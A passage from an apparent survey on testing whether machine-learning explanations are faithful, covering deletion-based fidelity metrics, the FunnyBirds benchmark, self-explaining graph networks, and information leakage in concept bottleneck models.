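In an invented example, a classifier gives "a slow but charming film" a probability of 0.90 of being a positive review, and the explanation highlights "charming". Removing that word lowers the probability to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. Keeping only that word lowers it to 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. Both are good scores. An explanation that highlighted "slow" would score badly, because removing that word would raise the probability.

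Neither deleting the highlighted words nor keeping only those words is enough to test an explanation on its own. In "a charming and delightful film", deleting "charming" may barely change the prediction because "delightful" is still there, even though the model uses both words. An explanation that highlights the whole review is sufficient to reproduce the prediction but doesn't show which words mattered. Researchers therefore fix the size of the explanation or repeat the test at several sizes.

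Fidelity counts correct answers instead of measuring probabilities. For $N$ test inputs with true labels $y_i$, Zheng and colleagues define

$$\text{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Bigl(\mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \mathbb{1}[f(x_i \setminus r_i) = y_i]\Bigr)$$

$$\text{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Bigl(\mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \mathbb{1}[f(r_i) = y_i]\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a model gets 90 of 100 reviews right, 40 without the highlighted words and 85 with only the highlighted words, then $\text{Fid}^+$ is 0.50 and $\text{Fid}^-$ is 0.05. A good explanation has a high $\text{Fid}^+$ and a low $\text{Fid}^-$.

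### Inputs unlike the training data

Covering a bird's wing with a grey rectangle produces an image unlike the whole photographs a classifier was trained on. If the classifier's score falls, the cause may be the missing wing or the unfamiliar rectangle. The test doesn't show which, so a poor explanation can get a good score. Zheng and colleagues found that random explanations sometimes get higher ordinary fidelity scores than explanations that match the known right answer.

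They studied the problem by adding random noise in six steps to explanations from established post-hoc methods, so that the order of quality was known. A good test should recover that order. Agreement is measured as a rank correlation, and for the test that removes highlighted parts, −1 is perfect.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the explanations came from Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from gradients at a late layer. The ordinary removal test scored +0.81, meaning it ranked the explanations in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Keeping only the highlighted pixels gave exactly the right order. On sensor data from boilers, the removal test worked well and the keeping test did badly. On film reviews, with one type of network, both tests worked without any remedy. The flaw therefore doesn't ruin every removal test, but it is hard to know in advance which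 ones it affects.

An early remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), blanks out the highlighted pixels in the training images and trains a new model on the altered images. The new model is used to blanks, but it can learn the class from their shape. For example, if the explanation outlines a bird, the blank area is shaped like a bird. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, ROAR scored +0.99, even worse than the ordinary test. ROAR also requires training a new model for every explanation method.

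F-Fidelity, the remedy of Zheng and colleagues, needs only one extra round of training. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share $\beta$ of the whole input. The test then removes a random fraction $\alpha$ of the highlighted part, and never more than the copy has learned to cope with. If the input has $n$ elements and the explanation highlights $s$ of them,

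$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0,\; \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the fraction the tester would otherwise remove. Take an image with 1,000 patches, 400 of them highlighted, and let $\alpha_0$ be 0.5 and $\beta$ be 0.1. Removing half of the highlighted patches would mean 200, but the copy has seen at most 100 missing. So $\alpha$ falls to 0.25, and the test removes 100 of the 400 at random.

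F-Fidelity scored −0.60 in the difficult CIFAR-100 case and a perfect −1 in the three other image comparisons with the same type of network. Zheng and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, F-Fidelity's removal score rises as the highlighted area grows to cover all the most influential elements and falls once the area is large enough. The peak can therefore indicate how many elements matter.

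The known order assumes that the original explanation was good, since adding noise to a bad one may not make it worse. F-Fidelity also tests the fine-tuned copy, which may rely on different parts of the input from the original network, because training with random gaps can make a network rely on more of the input. With a self-explaining network, fine-tuning could also change the built-in explanation. The main experiments used only post-hoc methods.

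Training the model with gaps from the start avoids the need for a copy. Steerling's masked training does this for text.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) did the same for images in *FunnyBirds*, the most direct comparison of built-in and post-hoc explanations. They rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images of artificial birds. The birds differ in five parts, with 4 types of beak, 6 of wings, 4 of feet, 3 of eyes and 9 of tail. They used 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as species.

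Because the birds are computer models, Hesse and colleagues could render the same scene without the beak instead of painting over it. They also removed a random number of parts, from none to all five, in half of the training images, so a bird without a beak is a normal input at test time. If only a beak and a tail remain, and three species share them, the network learns to give each species a probability of one third.

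To compare different kinds of explanation, the benchmark converts each one into scores for the five parts. For a heat map, a part's score is the sum of the values inside its outline. A part counts as important if its score exceeds a threshold, set as a share of the total. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, gives the threshold's range as 1% to 50%. The program chooses the threshold that best balances including the parts that matter against leaving out those that don't.

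Hesse and colleagues then calculate three scores between 0 and 1. Completeness covers both kinds of deletion described above, rising when the important parts alone preserve the prediction and when removing them changes it. It also rises when those parts are enough to identify the species, and falls when the explanation includes parts that hardly matter.

Correctness, which is closest to faithfulness as defined earlier, compares the order of the part scores with the effects of removing each part separately:

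$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

Here $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the part scores for image $n$ and the drops in the model's output. An explanation whose ranking of the parts is unrelated to their ranking by drop in output scores 0.5.

Contrastivity tests whether explanations for different species differ in the right way. If a bird shares its beak and feet with one species and its wings and tail with another, the explanation for each species should favour the parts the bird shares with that species. The score expected by chance is again 0.5. The overall score is the average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity.

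Hesse and colleagues tested 24 pairings of a network and an explanation method. Twenty were post-hoc methods on three standard networks, with these overall scores:

| Post-hoc method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE (covers random areas of the image) | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
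| Pixel value times gradient | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Chefer LRP (for transformers) | – | – | 0.86 |
| Attention rollout (for transformers) | – | – | 0.52 |

The low scores for LIME and rollout are misleading. Hesse and colleagues used LIME only to mark areas as important or not, which doesn't rank the parts, so they entered a zero for both correctness and contrastivity. LIME's completeness was between 0.86 and 0.91, about as good as integrated gradients'. Rollout can't explain different classes separately, so it got a zero for contrastivity.

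The other four pairings used networks with built-in explanations. BagNet classifies from patches of 33 × 33 pixels, and its heat map shows how much evidence each patch provides. X-DNN omits the usual constant terms, so it can compute integrated gradients in a single step. The table compares these networks with the best post-hoc results.

| Network and explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall | Accuracy |
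|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 100% |
| B-cos | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 96% |
| X-DNN | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 99% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 94% |
| ViT-B/16 with Chefer LRP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 98% |
| VGG16 with Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 99% |
| ResNet-50 with integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 100% |

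BagNet has the highest overall score and loses no accuracy. Hesse and colleagues suggest that it scores highest because it processes different parts of the image more independently, as a heat map implies. They rank Chefer LRP second, though Grad-CAM on VGG16 has the same score to two decimal places.

The B-cos network had a higher overall score than every post-hoc method on the same ResNet-50 backbone, but it led integrated gradients by about 0.01. When Hesse and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 twice, the overall score for integrated gradients changed by 0.008, so the lead may reflect variation between training runs. The B-cos explanation was better at ordering the parts and worse at separating species. The network itself was also less accurate than the plain ResNet-50 and relied more on the background.

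These results don't show a general advantage for built-in explanations. Without LIME and rollout, which have undefined scores, the sixteen remaining post-hoc pairings average 0.75, the same as the four self-explaining networks. These averages depend on which methods were tested, and ProtoPNet lowers the self-explaining average. But a post-hoc method, RISE on the vision transformer, had the highest correctness score, 0.79.

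Correctness scores were low throughout. BagNet's 0.76 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.52, and the 0.59 for integrated gradients on ResNet-50 to only 0.18. These explanations usually identify the parts that matter but are much less reliable about which matters most. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the scores may also be low because one number per part is too simple a description of what the networks do.

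### Why ProtoPNet did badly

ProtoPNet's correctness of 0.24 corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, so it tended to put the parts in the wrong order and did worse than random ordering. This is surprising because the network's prediction is an exact weighted sum of similarities to training patches.

Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 of the patches the model displayed. Only 51% touched the same part of the bird as the prototype they were meant to resemble. About 26% touched no bird part at all, and 18.5% included four or five parts. An explanation that one beak looks like another isn't much use if the patch shows the whole bird or the background.

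The similarities are still part of ProtoPNet's calculation, so the error probably arises when a vector is matched to a patch of the photograph. Each vector in the grid comes from many convolutional layers and can depend on a much larger area than the box drawn around it. The explanation may therefore identify the wrong pixels even if it describes the vectors exactly.

The test itself may also account for some of the low score. Hesse and colleagues multiplied each box's similarity by its class weight to get its importance, then added up these values for each part. They acknowledge that there may be no single correct way to convert an explanation into part scores, and that comparing different types of explanation is "not absolutely fair". ProtoPNet was the only method they scored from boxes. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) examines how the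 benchmark treats such networks. However, the patch count supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on the conversion into scores.

The birds are also much simpler than real ones. Learning to recognise birds with missing parts may encourage a network to treat the parts separately, which would make the network easier to explain than an ordinary classifier. Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural images as well, and doubt that a single score can rank explanation methods properly.

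### What later papers did with the benchmark

Later papers often used FunnyBirds to test new post-hoc methods on standard networks. *OMENN* (2024) did so with the original VGG16 and vision transformer, and *ConEx* (2026) with the ResNet-50. *ConEx* uses the benchmark because deleting pixels from natural images produces unfamiliar inputs.

*Tell me why* (2025), which proposes a self-explaining classifier built on large pretrained vision models, explains why real bird photographs are a poor substitute. The usual collection marks each part with a single point, so testers draw a box of fixed size around the point, and the box may not fit the beak or the wing. A test of whether a prototype consistently shows one part therefore partly measures how well the boxes fit.

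*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) makes the rankings look less secure. It tested explanations on FunnyBirds images in which parts had been painted over to match their surroundings or given a different texture. Kernel SHAP, which estimates importance by removing features, came first on another benchmark that deletes single regions, but it fell behind two other methods on the altered birds. A method can thus do well because it uses the same kind of change as the test, and its scores may not predict the effect of a different change. A deletion score is only indirect evidence of what would happen if, for example, the wing were a different colour.

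### Testing phrases from film reviews

For text, Rajagopal and colleagues compared SelfExplain's phrases with other explanations by training a new classifier on the phrases alone. They used at most two phrases per review, covering no more than a fifth of the text. The idea is that a good explanation should contain enough information to predict the label.

The new classifier was 84% accurate with SelfExplain's phrases from the review itself, compared with 90% with the full reviews. It reached 81% with words chosen by attention weights and at most 70% with words chosen by the post-hoc gradient method.

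This test doesn't remove anything from SelfExplain's input. The new classifier is trained to use the phrases, and a phrase can predict the label without having influenced the original model. For example, a method that reads the whole review and outputs the word "good" whenever it classifies the review as positive would score very well, because the new classifier could predict the label from that word alone.

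A classifier given the phrases that SelfExplain retrieved from the training set reached 93% accuracy, which is higher than with the full review. Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that these phrases help to clarify the review. A simpler explanation may be that SelfExplain retrieves them with the same vector it uses to predict the class. SelfExplain's own accuracy on film reviews is around 95%, so a classifier that receives these phrases can largely copy its prediction. The phrases can therefore indicate the prediction well without being a reason for it.

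Rajagopal and colleagues also removed the top-ranked phrases from 50 reviews, and SelfExplain's accuracy fell by about 14%, or around seven reviews. This is some evidence that the phrases matter to the model. However, they didn't compare this fall with the effect of removing random phrases of the same length or phrases chosen by a post-hoc method, so it's unclear whether 14% is large.

### Self-explaining graph networks

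Graph networks, which process nodes and edges such as a molecule's atoms and bonds, are a good place to test built-in explanations because many of these explanations are meant to show the only part of the graph that the prediction uses. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design, in which one module selects a small part of the graph and another predicts the label from that part. If the prediction used only that part, removing the rest of the molecule would not change it.

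*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether four self-explainable graph neural networks give faithful explanations. GISST learns an importance score for each edge and presents the highest-scoring edges as its explanation. ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN compare the graph with learned prototypes, much as ProtoPNet does with photographs, and show the nodes and edges that matched.

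The data were two sets of molecules and two sets of artificial graphs. All four have two classes, so fidelity, as Christiansen and colleagues define it, is simply the share of predictions that change. They also measured how far the class probabilities move when only the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ of a graph $G$ is left:

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = 1 - \exp\bigl(-\text{KL}\bigl(p(Y \mid G)\,\|\,p(Y \mid \mathcal{E})\bigr)\bigr)$$

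KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, so a value near zero means that they hardly move. Most importantly, they repeated every measurement with a random part of the graph of the same size. Some of the results were:

| Data | Network | Changed after removing the explanation | After removing a random part | Changed when keeping only the explanation | When keeping only a random part |
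|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-brain barrier molecules | PIGNN, version P | 33% | 22% | 7% | 20% |
| Blood-brain barrier molecules | GISST | 16% | 20% | 29% | 21% |
| Mutagenic molecules | ProtGNN | 34% | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Artificial graphs with one motif | PIGNN, version T | 58% | 56% | 21% | 57% |
| Artificial graphs with one motif | PIGNN, version P | 1% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

The last row shows a clear failure of the explanations. In these graphs, a small motif, either a house shape or a ring of five nodes, fully determines the class. The network classified every test graph correctly, but removing the explanation from the graph had almost no effect, and keeping only the explanation changed more than half of the predictions. The explanations therefore mostly left out whatever the network used to recognise the motif.

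Across the fourteen combinations that Christiansen and colleagues considered reliable, keeping only the explanation worked better than keeping only a random part in eleven, but removing the explanation worked better than removing a random part in only seven. The results also varied considerably between runs, and the same network could do well on one data set and badly on another. The random comparison makes these findings more convincing, since a random part of the same size also leaves an unfamiliar graph. It also shows that a perfect score can be uninformative. ProtGNN had a perfect unfaithfulness score of zero on the mutagenic molecules, but so did random parts, because the network's probabilities hardly changed whatever was left of the molecule.

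If a network uses almost every atom a little, it may have no small explanation that passes the test. But that can't explain the failure on the artificial graphs, where a small motif was enough. Christiansen and colleagues suspect that the prototype networks are faithful to their prototypes but lose that faithfulness when they translate a prototype match into nodes and edges. This fits what happened with ProtoPNet's patches.

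Azzolin, Longa, Teso and Passerini (2024) studied faithfulness in regular and self-explaining graph networks, and *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) deals with self-inconsistent explanations.

### Explaining a whole class of graphs

Prototypes are supposed to represent a class, not just one graph. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do. The paper's own network, GraphOracle, collects small subgraphs from the training data by random walks. It measures how similar a new graph is to each subgraph and predicts the class from these similarities. The subgraphs with the greatest weight for a class are its explanation.

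Their deletion test masks the similarities instead of removing atoms. It applies the formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency to the probability of the true class, then subtracts the second value from the first. On the mutagenic molecules, masking the more important half of GraphOracle's subgraphs lowered that probability by 33 percentage points, and keeping only that half lowered it by less than 0.1. For ProtGNN, the drops were 3.9 and 3.4 points, so its supposedly important prototypes mattered hardly more than the others. PGIB, another prototype network, did even worse: masking its important prototypes did not change the probability, and keeping only those prototypes lowered it by 21.5 points.

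This is good evidence that the prototypes of ProtGNN and PGIB explain classes poorly, at least on these data. Liu and colleagues point out that PGIB also feeds information about the individual graph into its prediction, which lets it bypass the prototypes. Hybrid concept models have the same problem, because their side channels let them bypass the concepts.

The masking test is weaker evidence for GraphOracle. Its classifier's only inputs are the similarities, so masking the important ones is bound to have some effect, much as setting a concept score to zero does in a concept bottleneck. Each similarity also depends on the whole molecule, so masking the similarity to a nitro group doesn't remove the nitro group, and the other similarities may still reflect it. The test is therefore little help in predicting what would happen if a chemist changed the molecule. Liu and colleagues also searched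 over many settings for GraphOracle but mostly used the published settings for the competing models.

The GraphOracle paper compares GraphOracle with post-hoc methods only through pictures of their explanations. Calculating deletion scores for the post-hoc methods would require finding each pattern inside every molecule, which is very slow in general. For the mutagenic class, GraphOracle's top subgraph contained the nitro group, which chemists know to be relevant, and the explanations from two post-hoc methods did not. But the post-hoc methods explained different networks, which may not have relied on the nitro group. GraphOracle's explanation is plausible because it agrees with chemistry, but the pictures can't show that it is more faithful to its network than the post-hoc explanations are to theirs.

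### Comparing scores from different models

Most of these experiments test each explanation against the model it explains. This is the right way to test faithfulness, but the scores are hard to compare across models because some models are easier to explain than others.

Suppose one network recognises a gull by its beak alone, and another by any two of its beak, wings and tail. In a test that removes these parts one at a time, a heat map over the beak gets a perfect score for the first network. No ranking of the parts can do well for the second, however good the explanation method is, because removing any single part leaves two others and changes nothing. The difference in scores would come entirely from the networks.

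In FunnyBirds, Grad-CAM scored 0.86 on VGG16 but only 0.69 on ResNet-50 and 0.66 on the vision transformer, with the same images and nearly the same accuracy. That difference is far larger than the one between B-cos and integrated gradients. BagNet's score might likewise be high because the network is simple. None of the 24 pairings applies a post-hoc method to BagNet, so integrated gradients might have explained it as well as its own heat map does.

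Whether this counts against BagNet depends on the question. Someone choosing a model benefits from a network that is easy to explain, whether the good results come from the network or from its heat map. But the distinction matters for the claim that an explanation is more faithful *because* it is built in. To test that claim, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change only the explanation.

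*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) compares the built-in explanations of a self-explaining model for tabular data with post-hoc explanations, deleting features in the order each explanation gives. It applies LIME, Kernel SHAP and other post-hoc methods to the same complete model that one of the built-in explanations describes. The test covers 500 cases from ten data sets, which the researchers chose before they tuned the explanations. Another version of the built-in explanation describes a different model, so its scores aren't comparable in the same way.

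Even with this design, the comparison is fair only if the rival methods have suitable settings. Kernel SHAP gets 64 evaluation samples per case, even for images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. It can't reliably estimate 784 scores from so few samples, so beating it on those images would be weak evidence for the built-in explanation. The paper describes the test as relevant to practical use, not as a test of causal relevance.

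## Experiments on whether concepts mean what their labels say

Deletion tests can show that a concept score affects a prediction, but not that the score measures what its label describes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

Suppose a model screens job applications, and its last layer multiplies the "sports" score by 2. A man and a woman describe the same number of years in the same football league, but his score is 0.8 and hers is 0.6 because the score also depends on clues to gender. "Sports" then contributes 1.6 to his result and 1.2 to hers. Both figures are exact, since setting the scores to zero would lower the results by those amounts. But a reader would conclude that the man had more sporting experience, when the 0.4 difference comes entirely from gender.

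This is leakage, and a test of concept accuracy can easily miss it, because with a cut-off of 0.5 the unit correctly marks both applicants as having played sports. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model's score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team because the name helps to predict "male".

### The first demonstrations

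Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used heat maps to find which pixels the concept scores depended on. They compared jointly and independently trained bottleneck models on bird photographs. The integrated gradients maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird in both models, and none of their methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". They found no concept that matched a meaningful part of the image, and concluded that the jointly trained model was already learning about the species before the concept layer.

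The labels may partly explain this. In the usual version of the bird data, every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, so a network can get "leg colour" right by recognising the species, even when the legs are out of view. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) warns against drawing general conclusions without testing on data where each image is labelled separately. The heat maps are also post-hoc explanations, so integrated gradients have the same limits here as elsewhere.

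In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment without heat maps. As *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes it, the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only two concepts, such as "is a 3" and "is a 4". The true values of these concepts show whether the digit is odd or even only for 3s and 4s. For the other eight digits, both values are "no", and half of those digits are odd. If all ten digits are equally common, the best possible accuracy is therefore 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%.

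A model can do better only if its scores carry more information than the two answers, which is possible because the last layer receives a number instead of a yes or no. For example, a score of 0.02 for "is a 3" could mean "no, and the digit is odd", while 0.01 could mean "no, and the digit is even". Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that such soft scores encode unwanted information.

In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed fixing this by rounding every score to yes or no before the last layer uses it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) tested a version of their model that also lets concept predictions depend on each other. That version was 75.5% accurate on birds, compared with 77.6% for an ordinary bottleneck model. On Shapes3D, where the task was to identify an object's shape in artificial scenes, it was 29.7%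 accurate, compared with 100% for the ordinary model. The Shapes3D concepts reveal very little about the shape, so almost all of the ordinary model's success must have come from leakage.

### The argument that there is no bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues think leakage follows from the way people train these models. The concept loss rewards a unit $z_j$ for predicting its concept $c_j$ but doesn't penalise it for encoding other things as well. In the worst case, one unit could encode the entire input, because a single number can hold a lot of information in its digits. For example, the sign could show whether the bird has a red shoulder patch, and the decimals could store anything else.

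They express the missing requirement as

$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Once someone knows whether the red patch is present, the score should reveal nothing more about the photograph.

Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty for departing from this. For yes-or-no concepts, the loss amounts to

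$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_Y + \beta\sum_j \mathcal{L}_{C_j} + \gamma\sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2$$

with a target $t_j$ of 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. A photograph with a red patch and a score of 3.9 incurs a penalty of $0.9^2 = 0.81$ (times $\gamma$). The penalty pulls all photographs with the patch towards the same number, which leaves no room for other information. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which blurs any small differences that remain. A useful side effect is that interventions become simpler. Koh and colleagues had to pick a percentile to represent "yes", whereas here "yes" is 3.

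To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known factors from the concept list, such as the colour of the floor and walls in Shapes3D. They then trained one classifier to predict a withheld factor $N$ from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. The difference gives the share of the uncertainty about $N$ that the scores remove:

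$$\frac{I(N; Z \mid C)}{H(N)}$$

$H(N)$ is the total uncertainty about the factor. The table shows this share ("leaked") and the accuracy on the final task.

| Model | Shapes3D, leaked | Shapes3D, accuracy | CIFAR-10, leaked | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Birds, leaked | Birds, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 45.5% | 100% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
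| Concept embedding model | 15.8% | 100% | 27.2% | 73.1% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Minimal bottleneck, weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal bottleneck, strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On real photographs, the ordinary bottleneck held almost as much outside information as the standard model, which supports the argument. The remedy worked completely on the artificial scenes but did little on CIFAR-10, even with a strong penalty. The remedy hardly affected concept detection. On birds, concept accuracy was 95.8% with the strong penalty and 96.3% in the ordinary bottleneck.

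The weak penalty's result of 2.5% on Shapes3D is less impressive than it looks. The model still identified every shape, although its concepts allow an accuracy of only about 30%, so its scores must have contained information about the shape. The measure didn't detect this because it covers only the withheld colours. Almudévar and colleagues argue that a drop in accuracy shouldn't count against their model, since it shows that the model relies less on hidden information. That is reasonable for someone who needs a complete explanation, but a user who needs to know the shape is unlikely to agree.

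Correcting concepts also worked better in minimal bottlenecks, and generally best in those with a weak or medium penalty. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting many concepts could increase the error, as Koh and colleagues had already seen with x-rays. On a set of animal photographs where no model leaked much, corrections worked about equally well for all the methods.

### Task leakage and leakage between concepts

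Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage without needing a withheld factor. They compare the predicted concepts $\hat c$ with the true ones $c$. Task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept has about the final label $y$. In the normalised form that Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, give, it is

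$$\text{task leakage} = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(\hat c; y) - I(c; y)\}}{H(y)}$$

Suppose a yes-or-no final label has one bit of uncertainty, the maximum. If knowing the true value of "sports" would remove 0.1 bits of that uncertainty and knowing the model's score for "sports" would remove 0.4 bits, the task leakage is 0.3 bits.

Leakage between two concepts $a$ and $b$ is the extra information that their predicted versions, $\hat a$ and $\hat b$, have about each other:

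$$\text{leakage between concepts} = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(\hat a; \hat b) - I(a; b)\}}{\sqrt{H(\hat a)\,H(\hat b)}}$$

Subtracting $I(a; b)$ matters because some concepts occur together in reality. Webbed feet and long wings may both be common in seabirds, and the metric shouldn't penalize a model for reflecting that.

Parisini and colleagues demonstrate both kinds on a toy task where the answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. In a model with rounded, independently trained concepts, the scores for the first concept were mostly close to 0 or 1, as they should be. In a jointly trained model with very little weight on the concept labels ($\lambda = 0.01$), the scores were distributed more like those for the final answer, so the unit labelled "concept 1" had largely become a unit for the answer.

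They trace leakage to an incomplete list of concepts, too little weight on the concept labels, concept representations with too much capacity, and a last layer that is too simple for the task. They also report that their measures are better than earlier ones at predicting how models respond to interventions.

However, a low value does not prove that an explanation is good. *Measuring What Matters* computed both measures for four designs on its artificial robots. Task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, and only 0.002 for an energy-based model, which scores how well concepts and labels fit together. But the energy-based model predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts did not need to carry extra information about the label, and they did not explain its predictions. These values come from a single training run.

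The formula can also understate leakage when a unit detects its concept badly. If a score loses 0.2 bits of legitimate information about the label and gains 0.2 bits from another source, the formula gives a task leakage of zero. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* instead starts with the concepts whose true values are least correlated with the label. If a classifier does better with the model's scores for those concepts than with their true values, the scores contain extra information about the label.

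### Training a model to leak less

Moreau and colleagues turned task leakage into a training penalty. Their model, f-CBM, classifies news articles from an abstract and a photograph, using 195 concepts. They estimate the mutual information with smooth curves instead of counts, so that gradient training can reduce it, and they square the difference:

$$\text{penalty} = \left(\frac{I_{\text{predicted}} - I_{\text{true}}}{H(y)}\right)^2$$

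Here $I_{\text{predicted}}$ and $I_{\text{true}}$ are the estimates of how much the predicted concept and the true one reveal about the label.

Squaring it means that the model also pays for losing information that the true concept has.

One of their examples is close to the "sports" case. Early in training, the "athletic performance" score was highest for sports articles, as expected, but it also clearly separated articles on food, music and technology from one another. The last layer could therefore have used this score to tell a food article from a music article. By the end of training, the scores for those three categories had nearly merged.

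The other change in f-CBM is to the last layer, which passes each concept score through a learned curve, rather than multiplying it by a weight, and adds up the results. The contribution of "championships" can then level off once its score is high. The explanation is still a sum, but a reader has to look at a curve to predict the effect of a correction. The change is meant to remove one of the causes that Parisini and colleagues identified, which is that training may distort the concept scores to make up for what a last layer with only straight-line weights can't do.

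The curves reduced task leakage by 30% and the error in detecting concepts by about half. The leakage penalty cut task leakage by 73%, while accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%. The penalty also reduced leakage between concepts, which it doesn't target. The table compares the full model with others on the smaller of two CLIP backbones. CT-CBM selects concepts that are easy to detect and uses a side channel that it removes after training.

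| Model | News, accuracy | News, task leakage | News, between concepts | Birds, accuracy | Birds, task leakage | Birds, between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 98.5% | – | – | 91.3% | – | – |
| Independent bottleneck | 97.3% | 0.027 | 0.004 | 66.2% | 0.032 | 0.012 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 98.1% | 0.388 | 0.130 | 69.8% | 0.063 | 0.025 |
| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.377 | 0.136 | 70.2% | 0.029 | 0.007 |
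| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.026 | 0.006 |

On the news data, f-CBM has very little leakage of either kind and is almost as accurate as the standard model. It was also the only model whose accuracy kept improving there as Moreau and colleagues corrected concepts one after another, while corrections made CT-CBM worse.

The bird results are weaker. The test covered only 15 species, and f-CBM was 12 points less accurate than the standard model. Moreau and colleagues also generated a text description of each bird from its attributes, so part of the input described the concepts in words. They say that f-CBM leaks far less than its rivals on every data set and backbone, but the independent bottleneck leaked less on birds with the larger CLIP backbone (0.025 compared with 0.045).

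A bigger reservation is that the "true" concept labels may be wrong. For the news articles, other models produced these labels by measuring how similar each text and photograph was to the concept's name. If those models give food articles too high a value for "athletic performance", the formula treats the error as part of the concept. Leakage measures can't detect such errors because they only compare a score with its label.

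### Wrong concepts without leakage

Schmalwasser and colleagues studied this problem in post-hoc concept bottlenecks, which learn their concepts from other images or from machine-made labels. They point out that such concepts can be unfaithful even without leakage. A unit that learns "striped" from abstract patterns might actually respond to strong contrast, and would then often misidentify which animals in photographs are striped. Its task leakage could still be zero, because it may hold no more information about the species than a correct "striped" label would.

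They had already found that the learned last layer hides such failures because it uses whatever information the scores contain. To expose the failures, they replaced that layer with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. On their artificial images of coloured shapes, the concept layer that had learned from very different-looking images got 77% of the concepts right, but classification accuracy with it fell from 100% to 21% under the fixed rule.

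The contrast was even greater when an object detector, Grounding DINO, supplied the labels. The concept layer got 85% of the concepts right and the learned last layer was again 100% accurate, but the rule scored 4%, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. Each image shows only a few of the possible shapes, colours and textures, and the detector often failed to find them. A unit that nearly always predicts "absent" is therefore usually right, which probably explains the 85%. But such predictions don't give the rule the information it needs, so average concept accuracy can be as misleading as task accuracy.

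Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose a check that needs no concept labels for the target images. They train a simple classifier to tell the borrowed images from the target images, using the backbone's activations. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the distance between the two sets is approximately

$$\hat d \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

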